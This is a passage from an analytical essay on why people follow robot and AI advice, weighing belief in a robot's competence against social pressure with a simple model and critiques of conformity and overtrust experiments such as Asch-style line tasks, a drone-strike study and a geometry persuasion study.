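Under pressure to agree, she also minds being far from the robot's answer. Let k be how much she minds a squared millimetre of that distance, compared with a squared millimetre of error. If w is the weight she thinks the robot deserves, her preferred weight becomes (w + k)/(1 + k). If she knows that the robot deserves a weight of 0.2 and k is 0.6, she moves halfway to the robot's answer. She would also move halfway without any pressure if she thought the robot was as precise as she is, or if she wrongly believed that her own typical error was 8 mm.

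### When errors are shared

People and robots often make the same mistakes. Glare on a weld, for example, may mislead both an eye and a camera. If the inspector is right on 70% of welds and the robot on 60%, and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on 12 welds in 100. If both are wrong on 20 instead, the robot alone is right on 10 and the inspector alone on 20, so q falls from 0.39 to 0.33. That is below the threshold of 0.35, so she would now overrule the robot even in public. Shared errors make disagreements rarer, but they also make the more accurate of the two more likely to be right when they disagree, so q rises if the robot is more accurate than she is.

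The best weight to give a robot's estimate also depends on whether its errors are correlated with the inspector's and whether it has a constant bias. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the 2 mm robot rises from 0.8 to 1, and the best weight on the 8 mm robot falls from 0.2 to 0. If the 2 mm robot also measured every crack 4 mm too long and the inspector did not correct for it, its best weight would fall from 0.8 to 0.44, even if their other errors were independent.

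Robots can also make the same mistakes as each other, which matters for experiments like that of Salomons and colleagues, in which players faced three robots. Suppose three robots, each 60% accurate, all contradict an inspector who is 70% accurate. If all the errors are independent, the robots are right with probability 0.59, and she should defer to them even though she is more accurate than any one of them. If the robots run the same software and always make the same mistakes, they count as one robot, and the probability falls back to 0.39. A player who switched to the robots' unanimous answer may therefore have had a modest opinion of each robot but treated their answers as independent.

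### Following some advice and not the rest

In the model, the inspector treats all disagreements alike, but a real inspector can often tell that a particular weld is hard to judge. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates how readily people accept an AI system's advice from how well they can tell right advice from wrong. Suppose the inspector is right 70% of the time and the robot 60%. If she accepts its advice on 80% of the welds where only the robot is right, and on 30% of those where only she is right, her accuracy rises to 76%, so advice from a less accurate robot can still help her.

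However, this distinction does not separate belief from pressure. An inspector who overrates the robot and one who fears her manager both accept advice more readily, but neither gets better at telling good advice from bad. Almog found that workers whose evaluator could see them switching accepted less advice, but they too were no better at choosing which advice to accept.

If a machine reports how confident it is, the person can use that as well. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) derives the level of stated confidence at which the machine is as accurate as the person. She should follow the machine above that level and keep her own answer below it.

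People also probably don't work out anything like q. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people how likely it was that a person in a photograph was over 21, before and after an AI system gave its view. Under the version of Bayes' rule that the paper tested, people who are nearly certain should change their estimates less than people who are unsure. But when the AI contradicted them, the people who were nearly certain changed their estimates most. Confident people could still adopt fewer of the AI's answers, since someone can drop from 98% to 80% sure and keep her answer. But the result means that the model is better at showing which causes can be confused than at predicting how much people will change their estimates.

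### What changes with privacy, stakes and feedback

The explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when the situation changes. The table assumes that the inspector is right 70% of the time, the robot is right 60% of the time, and she has only one reason for following it. Her only false belief is the one named at the top of the column, and the inspector under pressure has no false beliefs.

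| Change | She overrates the robot | She underrates herself | She is under pressure (c/B = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can see her answer | Keeps following | Keeps following | Stops |
| Being right becomes more valuable | Keeps following | Keeps following | Stops once B has risen by about 38% |
| She learns the robot's real accuracy | Stops | Keeps following | Keeps following |
| She learns her own real accuracy | Keeps following | Stops | Keeps following |

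The predictions about stakes follow from the threshold. Without pressure, the threshold is 0.5 whatever B is, so a larger reward for being right changes nothing. With pressure, increasing B makes c smaller relative to B, and the threshold rises towards 0.5.

In practice, a change may affect more than one thing. Higher stakes could make the manager more insistent, which would raise c along with B. An experimenter who announces that the robot is often wrong may also be giving people permission to disobey it. A drop in following after feedback doesn't rule out pressure. The inspector under pressure would stop following the robot too if she learned it was right only half the time, because with c at 0.3 of B she needs it to be right about 56% of the time.

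People may also never receive the feedback that would correct them. Gao and Lee point out that people can learn how well some machines work only by using them. For example, people can judge a photocopier's automatic sorting only by relying on it, whereas air traffic controllers can see how well their radar is working even when they don't accept what it shows. People can also lack feedback on their own abilities. An inspector who lets the robot decide before she has looked at the weld never finds out how often she would have been right, so her self-doubt can last.

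Many formal models of trust in robots do not treat pressure as a separate factor. Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette (2020), in *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, found that many use performance as a main input. One, OPTIMo, estimates a supervisor's trust from how the task is going, how often the robot fails and how often the supervisor steps in. If she does not step in because her own boss is watching, a model like this could overestimate her trust in the robot.

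Asking people what they believe helps, but pressure can also affect their answers. Rezaei Khavas (2021) warns in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that participants may adjust their questionnaire answers, consciously or not, to what the experimenters seem to want. A volunteer who followed a robot to please the researchers may give it a high rating for the same reason.

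## Evidence that perceived competence makes people follow

If people follow robots because they think them competent, then people who think a robot is more competent should follow it more, and changing their opinion of it should change how much they follow it. An experiment in a smoky hallway offers few chances to test this. Some experiments come closer by having people answer a question alone, showing them a robot's answer, and then letting them change their own.

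### Three robots that agree

Salomons and colleagues adapted their game from the card game Dixit. In each of 20 rounds, the player got a word such as "irony" and chose which of six whimsical pictures fitted it best. Three robots at the table, 15 cm snowman-shaped toys, appeared to choose too. The player could then change her answer. Afterward, a fourth robot announced the correct picture on a shared screen, which also showed everyone's final choice by name.

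Before giving a final answer, 15 of the 30 players saw how many votes each picture had, while the other 15 saw only the pictures. In six critical rounds, the robots all voted for a plausible picture that the player had not chosen. Players who saw the votes switched to the robots' picture in 29% of these rounds, compared with 6% for players who did not. By design, the player's first choice was right in three of the critical rounds and the robots' choice was right in the other three, so a player who always switched would have scored the same as one who never did.

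The researchers infer that players thought the robots might be better than them at the game. But players who thought that and only wanted to be right would probably have followed the robots in more than 29% of critical rounds. In the other 71%, they kept their own answer even though all three robots disagreed with them, so most of the time they can't have thought the robots were more likely to be right. They may have thought so when a word left them unsure.

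In the critical round with the word "control", every player chose the same picture and nobody switched. Salomons and colleagues take this as a sign that peer pressure alone would not make people conform to robots. The result is evidence against strong pressure. But in the model of the weld inspector, mild pressure only changes the answers of people who are already fairly unsure, so it would not have changed any answers in this round either.

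The main evidence that players were judging the robots' ability is what they did after learning who had been right:

| What the player did in one critical round | Whether the robots were right | How often such players switched in the next critical round |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the robots' answer | Right | 55% |
| Switched to the robots' answer | Wrong | 29% |
| Kept her own answer | Right | 26% |
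| Kept her own answer | Wrong | 25% |

The researchers emphasise the players who had switched. If the robots had then turned out to be wrong, these players switched about half as often the next time, which looks like a loss of trust. One player wrote that he at first expected robots to be good at the task, but later ignored them because they were mostly wrong.

The players who had kept their own answers are harder to explain this way. They received the same evidence about the robots, yet whether the robots had been right made almost no difference to them. If players were keeping track of the robots' ability, a success should also have impressed those who had not followed. Players seem more likely to have repeated a choice that had worked and dropped one that had not, though some who kept their answers may have decided early on to ignore the robots.

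The numbers are also small. A rate of 29% over 90 critical rounds is 26 switches, so the difference between 55% and 29% could easily be chance. The paper also reports that 56% of players who switched and were wrong never switched again. But a player who switches in a quarter of critical rounds, regardless of earlier results, would also have a 56% chance of not switching in either of the next two.

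Even if players did lose trust in the robots, it would be unclear which belief had changed. In a critical round, a player who learns that the robots were wrong also learns that her own first answer was right, so she may think the robots are less competent than she had assumed, that she is more competent, or both.

### The reasons the players gave

After the game, the researchers asked players whether they had ever changed an answer because of the robots, and why. In the group that saw the votes, 69% gave reasons that the researchers coded as "robot intelligence", and nobody mentioned peer pressure. (The percentages fit 9 answers out of 13, so a couple of players may have left the question blank.)

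However, the code covered both players who thought the robots were smarter than themselves and players who thought a group does better than an individual. One quoted answer, that the "majority is usually correct", would apply equally to three strangers. As the example of the inspector facing three robots showed, it can be reasonable to defer to three advisers who agree even if each is worse than you. So the 69% is not the share of players who thought the robots were better at the game. The questionnaire had an item on exactly that, but it is the one item whose results the paper leaves out.

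Players' explanations for changing their answers may not be reliable. A third of the control group said they had changed answers because of the robots, although they could not see the robots' first choices. They had seen the robots' final choices in earlier rounds, so they may have been guessing which picture the robots would pick. But they may also have been agreeing with an explanation included in the question.

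Players also rated how much pressure they had felt to change their answers. Those who saw the votes gave an average rating of 2.73 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for those who did not. (The paper describes the scale as running from agreement to disagreement but treats high scores as more pressure, so the description is presumably a mistake.) Among the 15 who saw the votes, the pressure they reported had a correlation of 0.63 with switching answers. With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

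Oddly, players who felt pressure didn't give it as a reason for changing their answers. They may have been reluctant to admit it, or meant something else by "pressure". One player changed an answer because he wasn't sure and the robots "all seemed sure". That is informational influence, but he could well have called it pressure. Salomons and colleagues are probably right that information was the main influence in a game with no obvious answers, but they did not show that players overestimated the robots' ability.

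### Advice worth more than people gave it

Using a single adviser removes the effect of group size. *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti, 2021) compared people who received the same quality of advice but believed it came from different partners. On each trial, two red dots flashed one after the other on a line, 8 to 16 cm apart. The participant touched a point further along the line to reproduce the distance, saw where the partner had supposedly touched, and chose a final position anywhere between those two points. Participants never learned the true distance.

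Of the 75 participants, 25 were paired with another person in a nearby room, 25 with a computer, and 25 with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. The same algorithm produced all three partners' answers, scattering them at random around the true length.

| Supposed partner | Average weight on its answers | Estimated weight at the start and end | Accuracy rating of the partner (1–10) | Accuracy rating of oneself (1–10) |
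|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.23 | 0.21, 0.25 | 5.52 | 6.16 |
| Computer | 0.26 | 0.24, 0.28 | 5.52 | 6.28 |
| Robot | 0.35 | 0.36, 0.34 | 6.24 | 6.40 |

People moved their answers significantly further towards the robot's than towards the human's or the computer's. Zonca and colleagues had predicted this, partly because earlier studies had found over-trust in robots. But people who give a robot's answers more weight than a human's are not over-trusting the robot if its answers deserve even more weight than that.

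On average, the algorithm's answers were off by 10% of the true length, and participants' own answers by about 20%. With these errors, the formula gives an ideal weight of 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01), or 0.80. This estimate is rough because it treats squared average errors as variances. For a more cautious estimate, the researchers made the algorithm 25% less variable than people in a pilot study, and if that had been its only advantage, the ideal weight would have been 1/(1 + 0.75²), or 0.64. By either estimate, people gave the robot's advice far too little weight, and they gave the same advice even less weight when it came from a human or a computer.

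Relying more on the robot probably made them more accurate. Someone who moved 35% of the way on every trial would have cut a typical error of 20% to about 13%, while someone who moved 23% of the way would have cut it to about 16%. Moving 80% of the way would have cut it to about 9%.

Participants rated the robot slightly lower than themselves (6.24 against 6.40), although its errors were half the size of theirs. Those ratings would justify moving roughly halfway towards the robot's answers, but participants moved less than that, as people usually do with advice. The first two parts of the claim, that people think the robot is better than they are and that they overestimate its performance, were both false in this experiment.

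The evidence better supports the third part, that people's opinion of the robot affects how far they follow it. For each point higher that people rated the robot relative to themselves, they gave its answers 0.043 more weight. The figure for the computer was similar, at 0.036. With the human partner, ratings and weight were unrelated. Zonca and colleagues conclude that people follow machines according to how competent they think the machines are, whereas social norms interfere when the partner is human. The second half of this conclusion fits a little awkwardly with the finding that people moved least towards the human. If they felt obliged to be agreeable, the obligation was weak, or something else outweighed it.

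Perceived competence also does not fully explain why the robot had more influence than the computer. Ratings did not differ significantly between the two partners. The robot's average rating, relative to participants' ratings of themselves, was 0.6 points better than the computer's. At 0.043 per point, this would add about 0.03 to the weight, less than a third of the gap in weight between the robot and the computer. The ratings may understate the role of belief because people gave them at the end, when the gap had narrowed. People in the robot group may have thought more highly of the robot at the start, before they had seen much of it.

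They had a reason to, because only they had met their partner. Before the experiment, iCub greeted them, followed their faces with its gaze, said they would play a game together, and pointed at a touch screen as if ready to begin. The researchers wanted people to see that it could perceive the lines and touch the screen, but told them nothing about its accuracy. The meeting may also have made people like the robot, and they believed it would see their final answers, so they may have wanted to please it. Zonca and colleagues think this unlikely, because the robot gave no social signals during the task. Letting the other groups meet their partners would have tested this. The three groups also came from two earlier studies, so they may have differed in more than their partners.

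### Random advice about whether to kill

People relied much more on a robot in an experiment where its advice was worthless. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), including Wagner from the mock fire study, had 135 people play a drone operator. The researchers first reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children. On each of 12 trials, participants saw eight pictures of places in about five seconds. Each picture had a symbol marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One picture then returned without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried.

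A life-sized humanoid robot, either physically in the room or projected, then gave its opinion. It had introduced itself by saying that it was programmed to process images but could make mistakes, and had stressed that the decisions were the participant's. In fact, it disagreed at random on half of the trials. The participant then identified the target again and decided whether to fire a missile.

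When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their decision to fire or hold back went against their first identification 61.9% of the time. When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds. Their first answers were right on 72.1% of trials, but only 53.8% of their answers were right after the robot disagreed.

If participants had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy would have fallen further, to about 46%. Assuming their first answers were as accurate on these trials as on the rest, they gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so they retained some sense of when they had been right. They were also less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, which suggests that they considered the consequences as well as the robot's accuracy.

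These people over-relied whenever they gave up a right answer, but doing so may have been reasonable. They were unsure of their memory, and a machine built to process images might well remember a symbol better. Unlike the people whom the guide robot led in circles, they had not watched this robot fail, and nobody told them which answers had been right.

The only clue that the robot was useless was how often it disagreed. Someone who knows that she is right 72% of the time should expect a robot that is right 90% of the time to disagree with her on about 4 trials out of 12, if their errors are independent. This one disagreed on about 6, a difference that is easy to miss. Someone who thinks she is guessing should expect any robot, good or bad, to disagree with her half the time, so she can't use the disagreement to judge the robot. Self-doubt can therefore keep people from discovering that a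 robot is unreliable, as well as making them more willing to follow it.

Participants' own confidence did predict what they did. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who kept their answers after the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who switched to the robot's answer. Those who switched were no more confident afterward, averaging 48. If they had thought the robot was much better than they were, they should have been more confident in its answer than in their own. It seems more likely that they were close to undecided, in which case a slightly higher opinion of the robot than of themselves, or slight pressure to agree with it, would have been enough to make them switch.

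Holbrook and colleagues tried to separate belief in the robot's competence from deference to authority by asking people how intelligent the robot seemed. People who rated it as more intelligent reversed their answers more often when it disagreed, and lost more confidence when they kept their answers. The researchers conclude that people changed their minds at least partly because they thought the robot was competent.

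This is good evidence that thinking a robot competent and following it go together. It is weaker evidence that the opinion came first, because people rated the robot after the task, and following it could also have raised their ratings. People rated the physical robot slightly more intelligent than the projection, 4.09 against 3.86 out of 5, and followed both equally, but such a small difference in ratings would have had a hard-to-detect effect on behaviour. A second experiment varied how humanlike the robot was. People again went along with the robot on most trials where it disagreed with them, and they trusted the most humanlike version modestly more than the least humanlike one.

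### Opinions before and after giving in

The timing of the questions mattered when a robot argued with secondary school students about geometry. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026) had 22 students in Sweden, aged 16 or 17, each solve a three-part problem with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. One of the researchers chose the robot's lines from a script through a hidden interface. The first two parts went smoothly. In the third, the students had to work out an angle, *Y*, from another angle, *a*. By a theorem they had recently studied, *Y* is twice *a*, but the robot claimed it was four times *a* and defended this with up to six arguments.

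All 22 students showed during the session that they knew how to get the right answer, 21 of them before the robot made its claim. Fourteen of them still accepted the robot's wrong answer, three immediately and eleven after a debate. This is a clearer case of over-reliance than the mock fire, because the students had just shown that their own judgement was right.

The researchers asked the students several times how much they trusted the robot's mathematical knowledge, and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. At the start, the students who would later give in after a debate and those who would hold out both averaged 0.75. Just before the disagreement, the averages were still close, at 0.84 and 0.78. The groups separated only after the debate, when trust had risen among the students who gave in and fallen among those who held out. When the students answered a slightly different question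 about ten minutes later, the gap was smaller, with averages of 0.69 and 0.58.

The students who followed the robot and those who didn't had trusted it equally before the task, but straight afterwards trust was strongly linked to following. Had the researchers asked only afterwards, they might have concluded that the students followed the robot because they trusted it. González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest that the students were justifying to themselves what they had just done. Three students said afterwards that there had been no disagreement. Zonca and colleagues and Holbrook and colleagues also collected their ratings after the task, so some of the link in those experiments may have arisen in the same way.

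Trust may still have influenced the students, even though both groups trusted the robot equally at the start. Both thought quite well of it, and if they had thought it hopeless at mathematics, perhaps nobody would have given in. A belief that everyone shares can help cause a behavior without explaining why only some people show it.

Beforehand, the students who held out had rated their own mathematics at 0.72 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while those who gave in after a debate had rated theirs at 0.48. The model predicts this difference if people compare the robot's ability with their own. The result is closer to the example of the clerk who underrates herself than to that of the clerk who overrates the robot. The students who gave in also used conversational AI systems far more often. The researchers suggest that frequent users may expect machines to provide competent information,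 but if so, it is odd that these students did not rate the robot's mathematics more highly from the start.

The groups had only eleven and eight students, so all these differences are tentative, and the researchers present them as hypotheses for later work. They also accept that some students may have given in out of compliance or to end the conversation. The robot kept arguing until a student agreed or it ran out of arguments, then asked whether to continue with the student's solution or its own. Two experimenters were also in the room.

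A student could also have found the robot's arguments convincing without believing that the robot was competent. One argument was that the solution had to take account of a second angle in the diagram, b, which sounds reasonable whoever says it. Being convinced in this way is still informational influence. In the experiments with pictures, lengths and symbols, the robots gave answers without reasons, so people had little basis for judging the answers except their opinions of the robot and of themselves.

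### How people come to think a robot competent

People have good reason to think a robot is reliable when it works day after day. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, studied this process by asking 110 people to imagine a four-week safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day they could either enjoy a trip into the jungle or make a dull drive to a village to check that the cat had eaten. The robot worked without fault for three weeks and then failed on three consecutive days, and the cat died unless the participant checked in time.

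| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 (robot fails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot (0–10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Checks in the week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

As trust rose, people checked less, and 58% of the cats died. This fits the idea that people rely on a robot more as their opinion of it improves. However, people could have checked less just because they found the dull drives more tiresome each week.

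The researchers also tried to change opinions directly. Before the trip, they showed each person a video of the robot preparing food either well or badly, along with either enthusiastic or disappointed customer reviews. They assigned the videos and reviews at random, so any effect on checking would have been good evidence that opinions cause reliance. The video had a large effect on initial trust, which averaged 6.5 after the good demonstration and 3.5 after the bad one. But neither the video nor the reviews significantly affected how often people checked or how many cats died.

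This evidence against the belief explanation is weakened by how similar the two video groups' opinions became. After a week of successful feeding, the difference in trust between them had shrunk to less than a point (7.6 against 6.8), so they held similar opinions for most of the time in which they were deciding whether to check. The experiment shows that experience can quickly replace a first impression, but we can't tell from it what would have happened if the impression had lasted.

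It is also debatable whether the owners of the dead cats had over-trusted the robot. Ullrich and colleagues use behavior as a stand-in for trust, so they count someone as over-trusting a system if they seem to trust it, or at least use it, beyond its actual capabilities. By that standard, anyone who failed to check during the breakdown over-trusted the robot. But three weeks without a fault are evidence of reliability, and nothing warned people that the robot was about to fail. If they made a mistake, it was assuming that the robot would keep working as it had. The positive reviews made the disappointment worse. After the failures, people who had read them trusted the robot less (2.98) than people who had read complaints (3.87).

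Studies of human–machine trust often have people do a task with a recommendation system and then show them the correct answers, so that they learn both their own accuracy and the system's. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, people in such studies are generally more willing to trust a more accurate machine. The people judging lengths and the drone operators never saw the correct answers, so they had to rely on what they already assumed about robots.

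These assumptions depend on the kind of question. In *Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance*, Gaudiello, Zibetti and colleagues (2015) had 56 adults in Paris answer two sets of questions with the robot iCub. One set covered facts that an instrument could measure, such as which of two objects was heavier or which of two sounds was higher. The other covered what suited a social situation, such as whether a bathing cap or flip-flops were better to take to a swimming pool. After each answer, the experimenter put the same question to the robot and then asked whether the participant wanted to change their answer.

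People adopted the robot's answer more often on the factual questions. A belief that robots measure things well but know little about swimming pools explains this better than pressure does. The same robot contradicted people in front of the same experimenter in both sets of questions, so if they had mainly wanted to be polite or to please the researchers, they should have given way about equally often.

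Self-confidence could also explain the result. Most adults have packed a swimming bag, but few are practised at comparing nearly equal weights, so participants may have been surer of themselves on the social questions without thinking less of the robot. Gaudiello and colleagues measured trust by whether people changed their answers, which cannot separate beliefs about their own ability from beliefs about the robot's, though both explanations involve beliefs. The researchers had also expected people to accept the robot's social judgement only if they already accepted its factual judgement. Instead, the few who followed it on social questions followed it less on factual ones, so people do not seem to have had a single opinion of how clever it was.

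*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, reports a similar division in participants' written comments. Participants who received a robot's advice often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong. Some of the same people thought the robot probably had good information, and one called it "useful for intel". None mentioned following it blindly. Those who agreed with its advice gave their own reasons, for example that fewer people would die.

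## Evidence that social pressure makes people follow

When people aren't sure of an answer, it is hard to tell whether they follow a robot out of belief or under pressure. In Asch's line task, people have little doubt about the answer. If a woman judges such lines correctly 99% of the time on her own and thinks a robot would get 90% of them right, she should give the robot only about an 8% chance of being right when they disagree. In the model of the weld inspector, she would follow it only if avoiding contradicting it mattered more than 83% as much to her as being right. Mild embarrassment could be enough, so if adults feel any real pressure to agree with robots, some of them should follow the robot in this task even when they think it is wrong.

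### Adults among robots

In 2014, Brandstetter and colleagues ran a version of Asch's line-judging experiment with four Nao robots, which are humanoids about 58 cm tall. People conformed to a group of humans but not to the robots. *Asch Meets HRI* (Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues, 2023) adds that participants also had to give the past tense of verbs, and that some of the questions were ambiguous. In 2016, Shiomi and Hagita also found no significant conformity to a group of robots.

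The robots in Brandstetter's experiment had no significant effect on people's answers, even when the lines were ambiguous. This counts against both social pressure and belief in the robots' ability as explanations for following robots, because people who were unsure of a line and thought the robots were good at judging lines had a reason to follow them.

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) followed Asch's procedure more closely. The researchers assigned 60 adults, aged 18 to 69, to judge lines alone, with three human accomplices, or with three Nao robots. The robots sat at the table, blinked, and sometimes looked at the participant after answering. On 12 of the 18 trials, the accomplices or robots all gave the same wrong answer before the participant spoke.

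On those trials, the human accomplices lowered the odds of a right answer by about 81% compared with judging alone, and 83% of the participants' mistakes matched the accomplices' answer. Participants who sat with the robots did slightly better than those who judged alone, but not significantly. With only 20 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a small effect. Going by the standard error, the robots may have lowered the odds by as much as 37%, but not by close to 81%.

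The adults in this experiment evidently didn't think of the robots as measuring instruments more accurate than themselves. Even someone who is right about 99% of lines should defer to an instrument that she believes is right about 99.9% of them, much as in Deutsch and Gerard's example. However, the researchers did not ask the adults how well they thought the robots could see.

Vollmer and colleagues present their result as a challenge to Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's influential idea that people automatically treat computers as social beings. In one of the experiments behind that idea, people rated a computer more highly when it asked for the rating itself than when they entered the rating on another machine. The findings are compatible, since flattering a computer a little is easier than giving an answer that one can see is wrong. If people are polite to machines in this way, researchers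 who let a robot ask for its own ratings may get inflated ones.

An online experiment by Elson, Derrick and Merino (2022) seems to show more conformity. In what looked like a video call, 119 young adults judged lines after seven Nao robots had answered. Bernotat and colleagues report that nearly half of them conformed to some extent (52.1% did not, compared with 26% of Asch's participants). But agreeing with the robots once or twice is weak evidence of pressure. Someone who misreads one line in 20, and picks the robots' line in half of those cases, has a 26% chance of matching them at least once in 12 trials. Conformity also dropped sharply in the second half of the session. Embarrassment might have worn off, but participants might equally have assumed at first that the robots could see well, and then changed their minds.

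### Children aged seven to nine

Vollmer and colleagues repeated their experiment with 43 children at a primary school. An experimenter told the children it was an "eye test". Twenty-one took it alone and 22 took it with the robots. When the robots gave wrong answers, the children who sat with them made significantly more mistakes than those who were alone, and 74% of those mistakes matched the robots' answer.

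Distraction does not explain the children's mistakes well. It should also have made the children do worse on trials where the robots were right, but they did slightly better, though not significantly. If distracted children were equally likely to pick either wrong line, only about half of their mistakes would have matched the robots' answer.

Robots can lead children to give wrong answers to easy questions, but it is less clear that peer pressure was the reason. Children may think that robots see better than they do, which would make this a case of informational influence. Tony Belpaeme, one of the researchers, suggested in the University of Plymouth's *Robots have power to significantly influence children's opinions* that children may have more of an affinity with robots than adults do. The paper also raises the possibility that the children were deferring to the adult who had brought the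 robots. Vollmer and colleagues reply that this would still be peer pressure, since robots usually belong to somebody and may pass on their owner's influence. That is a reasonable worry about robots that advertise to children, but it changes the explanation, since a child who gives way because an adult set up the test might give way just as readily to a recording.

The researchers did not test children with a group of other children, because all but one child would have had to act convincingly. So we don't know whether children yield more to robots or to each other.

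### One robot among people

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Adults still can't resist*, argue that the evidence that adults resist robots is incomplete because it comes from putting one person alone with a group of robots, which is unusual, and that a robot is more likely to be in the minority among humans. When they tested that situation with a single Nao robot, adults tended to conform.

The difference, then, was who made up the rest of the group. Asch had found that people conform much less once a single member of the group disagrees with the rest, even if that member gives a different wrong answer. A robot that agrees with the people at the table keeps the group unanimous, so its answer may add to the pressure even if nobody minds disagreeing with a robot. The participant would be embarrassed in front of the people, and the robot's answer would only make her more isolated. To show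 that robots themselves exert pressure, researchers would need to find that a robot's agreement increases conformity more than the same answer on a screen does.

Researchers have suggested other reasons why results differ. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) points to people's relationship with the robots, the quality of the interaction and the experimental set-up. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) cites evidence that robots produce more normative conformity when they look or act more like humans. Vollmer and colleagues wonder whether adults form social bonds only with adult-sized robots. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments differ in so many ways that we can't tell which explanation is right by comparing their results.

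### Being outnumbered

Three years after their picture-matching game, Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues published *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots* (2021), in which 63 people played a subjective game with three robots. The players again gave a preliminary answer and then a final one, and the researchers counted how often they changed to the robots' answer.

The conditions differed in how much players learned about the robots' answers and in whether players knew they were in the minority. Players who learned more about the answers conformed more, which Salomons and colleagues take as evidence of informational influence. Players who knew they were in the minority also conformed more, and they reported feeling more pressure from the robots. The more pressure players reported, the more often they conformed. The researchers take this as evidence of normative influence and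 conclude that robots can have both kinds of influence.

However, being outnumbered is also evidence that one is wrong, as it was for the inspector facing three robots. Suppose a player choosing between two pictures thinks that she and each robot are right 60% of the time, with independent errors. If she sees only one robot's answer and it differs from hers, the robot is as likely to be right as she is. If she sees three robots' answers and all differ from hers, the chance that the robots are right rises to 69%. She would therefore have a reason to switch when she learned that she was alone, even if she didn't care about the robots' approval.

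Telling players more about the robots' answers may likewise have increased the pressure on them, because a player who doesn't know which picture the robots chose can't agree out of politeness or feel awkward about disagreeing. Both comparisons therefore mix the two influences to some degree.

The players' reports of pressure are better evidence for normative influence, because information alone need not make anyone feel pressured. But, as in the earlier game, it is unclear what players meant by pressure, and those who switched often may have inferred afterwards that they had felt it. The experiment makes it likely that informational and normative influence both contributed to the conformity, but it does not show how much each contributed.

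People can also change their minds when no robot is asking them to. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* describes an experiment by Kaneko and colleagues in which people watched a humanoid robot persuade another agent. Watching had a larger effect on how much they liked the topic than direct persuasion did. Direct persuasion should put more pressure on a person than watching does, so pressure is an unlikely explanation. The onlookers may have taken the other agent's change of mind as a sign that the argument was good.

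### Politeness toward a robot

Zonca and colleagues cite Hertz and Wiese, who compared human, robot and computer advisers, for the finding that people usually conform to robots only when they are unsure what to do. Similarly, *Mind in the Machine* (2018) summarises earlier studies as showing that people conform more when a task is harder and the adviser seems more competent, whatever kind of adviser it is. This is how people should behave if they treat robots as sources of information.

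It would also be consistent with mild politeness, which matters most when people have no firm answer of their own. Zonca and colleagues found signs of politeness, mostly toward humans, in an experiment on judging lengths. People gave a partner's answer less weight the further it was from their own. When the gap grew by 10% of the true length, the weight fell by about 0.044 if they thought the partner was a computer, 0.030 if they thought it was a robot, and only 0.006 if they thought it was a person. They seem to have been less willing to dismiss a person's answer when it was far from their own, although they gave the person's answers the least weight overall. The robot fell in between, so people may have been a little polite to it too.

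In *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence*, Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021) tested whether people would return a favour to a robot. The same 50 participants who had judged lengths with the robot or the computer took turns with that partner to make the final decision in a new task. On its turns, the partner moved a long way toward the participant's estimate in one block of trials and mostly kept to its own in another.

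The more the partner yielded, the lower people rated its accuracy relative to their own. The table compares their behaviour with that in the earlier task, where their own estimates were off by about 20% of the true length.

| Partner | How it decided | Change in participants' own error (percentage points) | Change in weight on the partner's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | Gave way | −2 | +0.03 |
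| Computer | Kept to its own answer | −2 | +0.04 |
| Robot | Gave way | +2 | None |
| Robot | Kept to its own answer | +1 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

People who worked with the computer became more accurate, apparently by learning from its estimates, while those who worked with the yielding robot became less accurate. Zonca and colleagues infer that the second group had lost confidence in the robot and stopped learning from it, yet this group gave its answers as much weight as before. Participants believed that the robot could see their final decisions, so the researchers suggest that they did not want to reveal their doubts to a partner that had been considerate.

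If this is right, people can behave as if they think more highly of a robot than they do. In *Does human-robot trust need reciprocity?*, Zonca and Sciutti (2021) apply the idea to earlier experiments and suggest that people may follow a faulty robot partly because they feel goodwill toward it, whatever they privately think of its reliability.

But the evidence for hidden doubts is indirect. During the earlier task, people had already been giving increasing weight to the computer's answers but not to the robot's, so the difference between the groups may partly continue that trend. People also did not reciprocate with the robot as they do with each other. In similar experiments, they gave more weight to a human partner's answers if the partner had given way to them. They gave slightly less weight to the robot's answers when it had given way than when it had not, although the difference was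 not significant.

The researchers also tested whether people were humouring the robot to keep their influence over it. They announced the last 11 decisions, after which there would be no further turns. The weight people gave the robot's answers then fell by 0.034 and the weight they gave the computer's fell by 0.016, but the two falls did not differ significantly. Zonca and Sciutti write that people were unwilling to disclose their distrust if they expected to interact with the robot again, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports. Even if politeness explained the whole fall for the robot, that fall was only about a tenth of the weight people had been giving its answers.

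### A robot that urges people on

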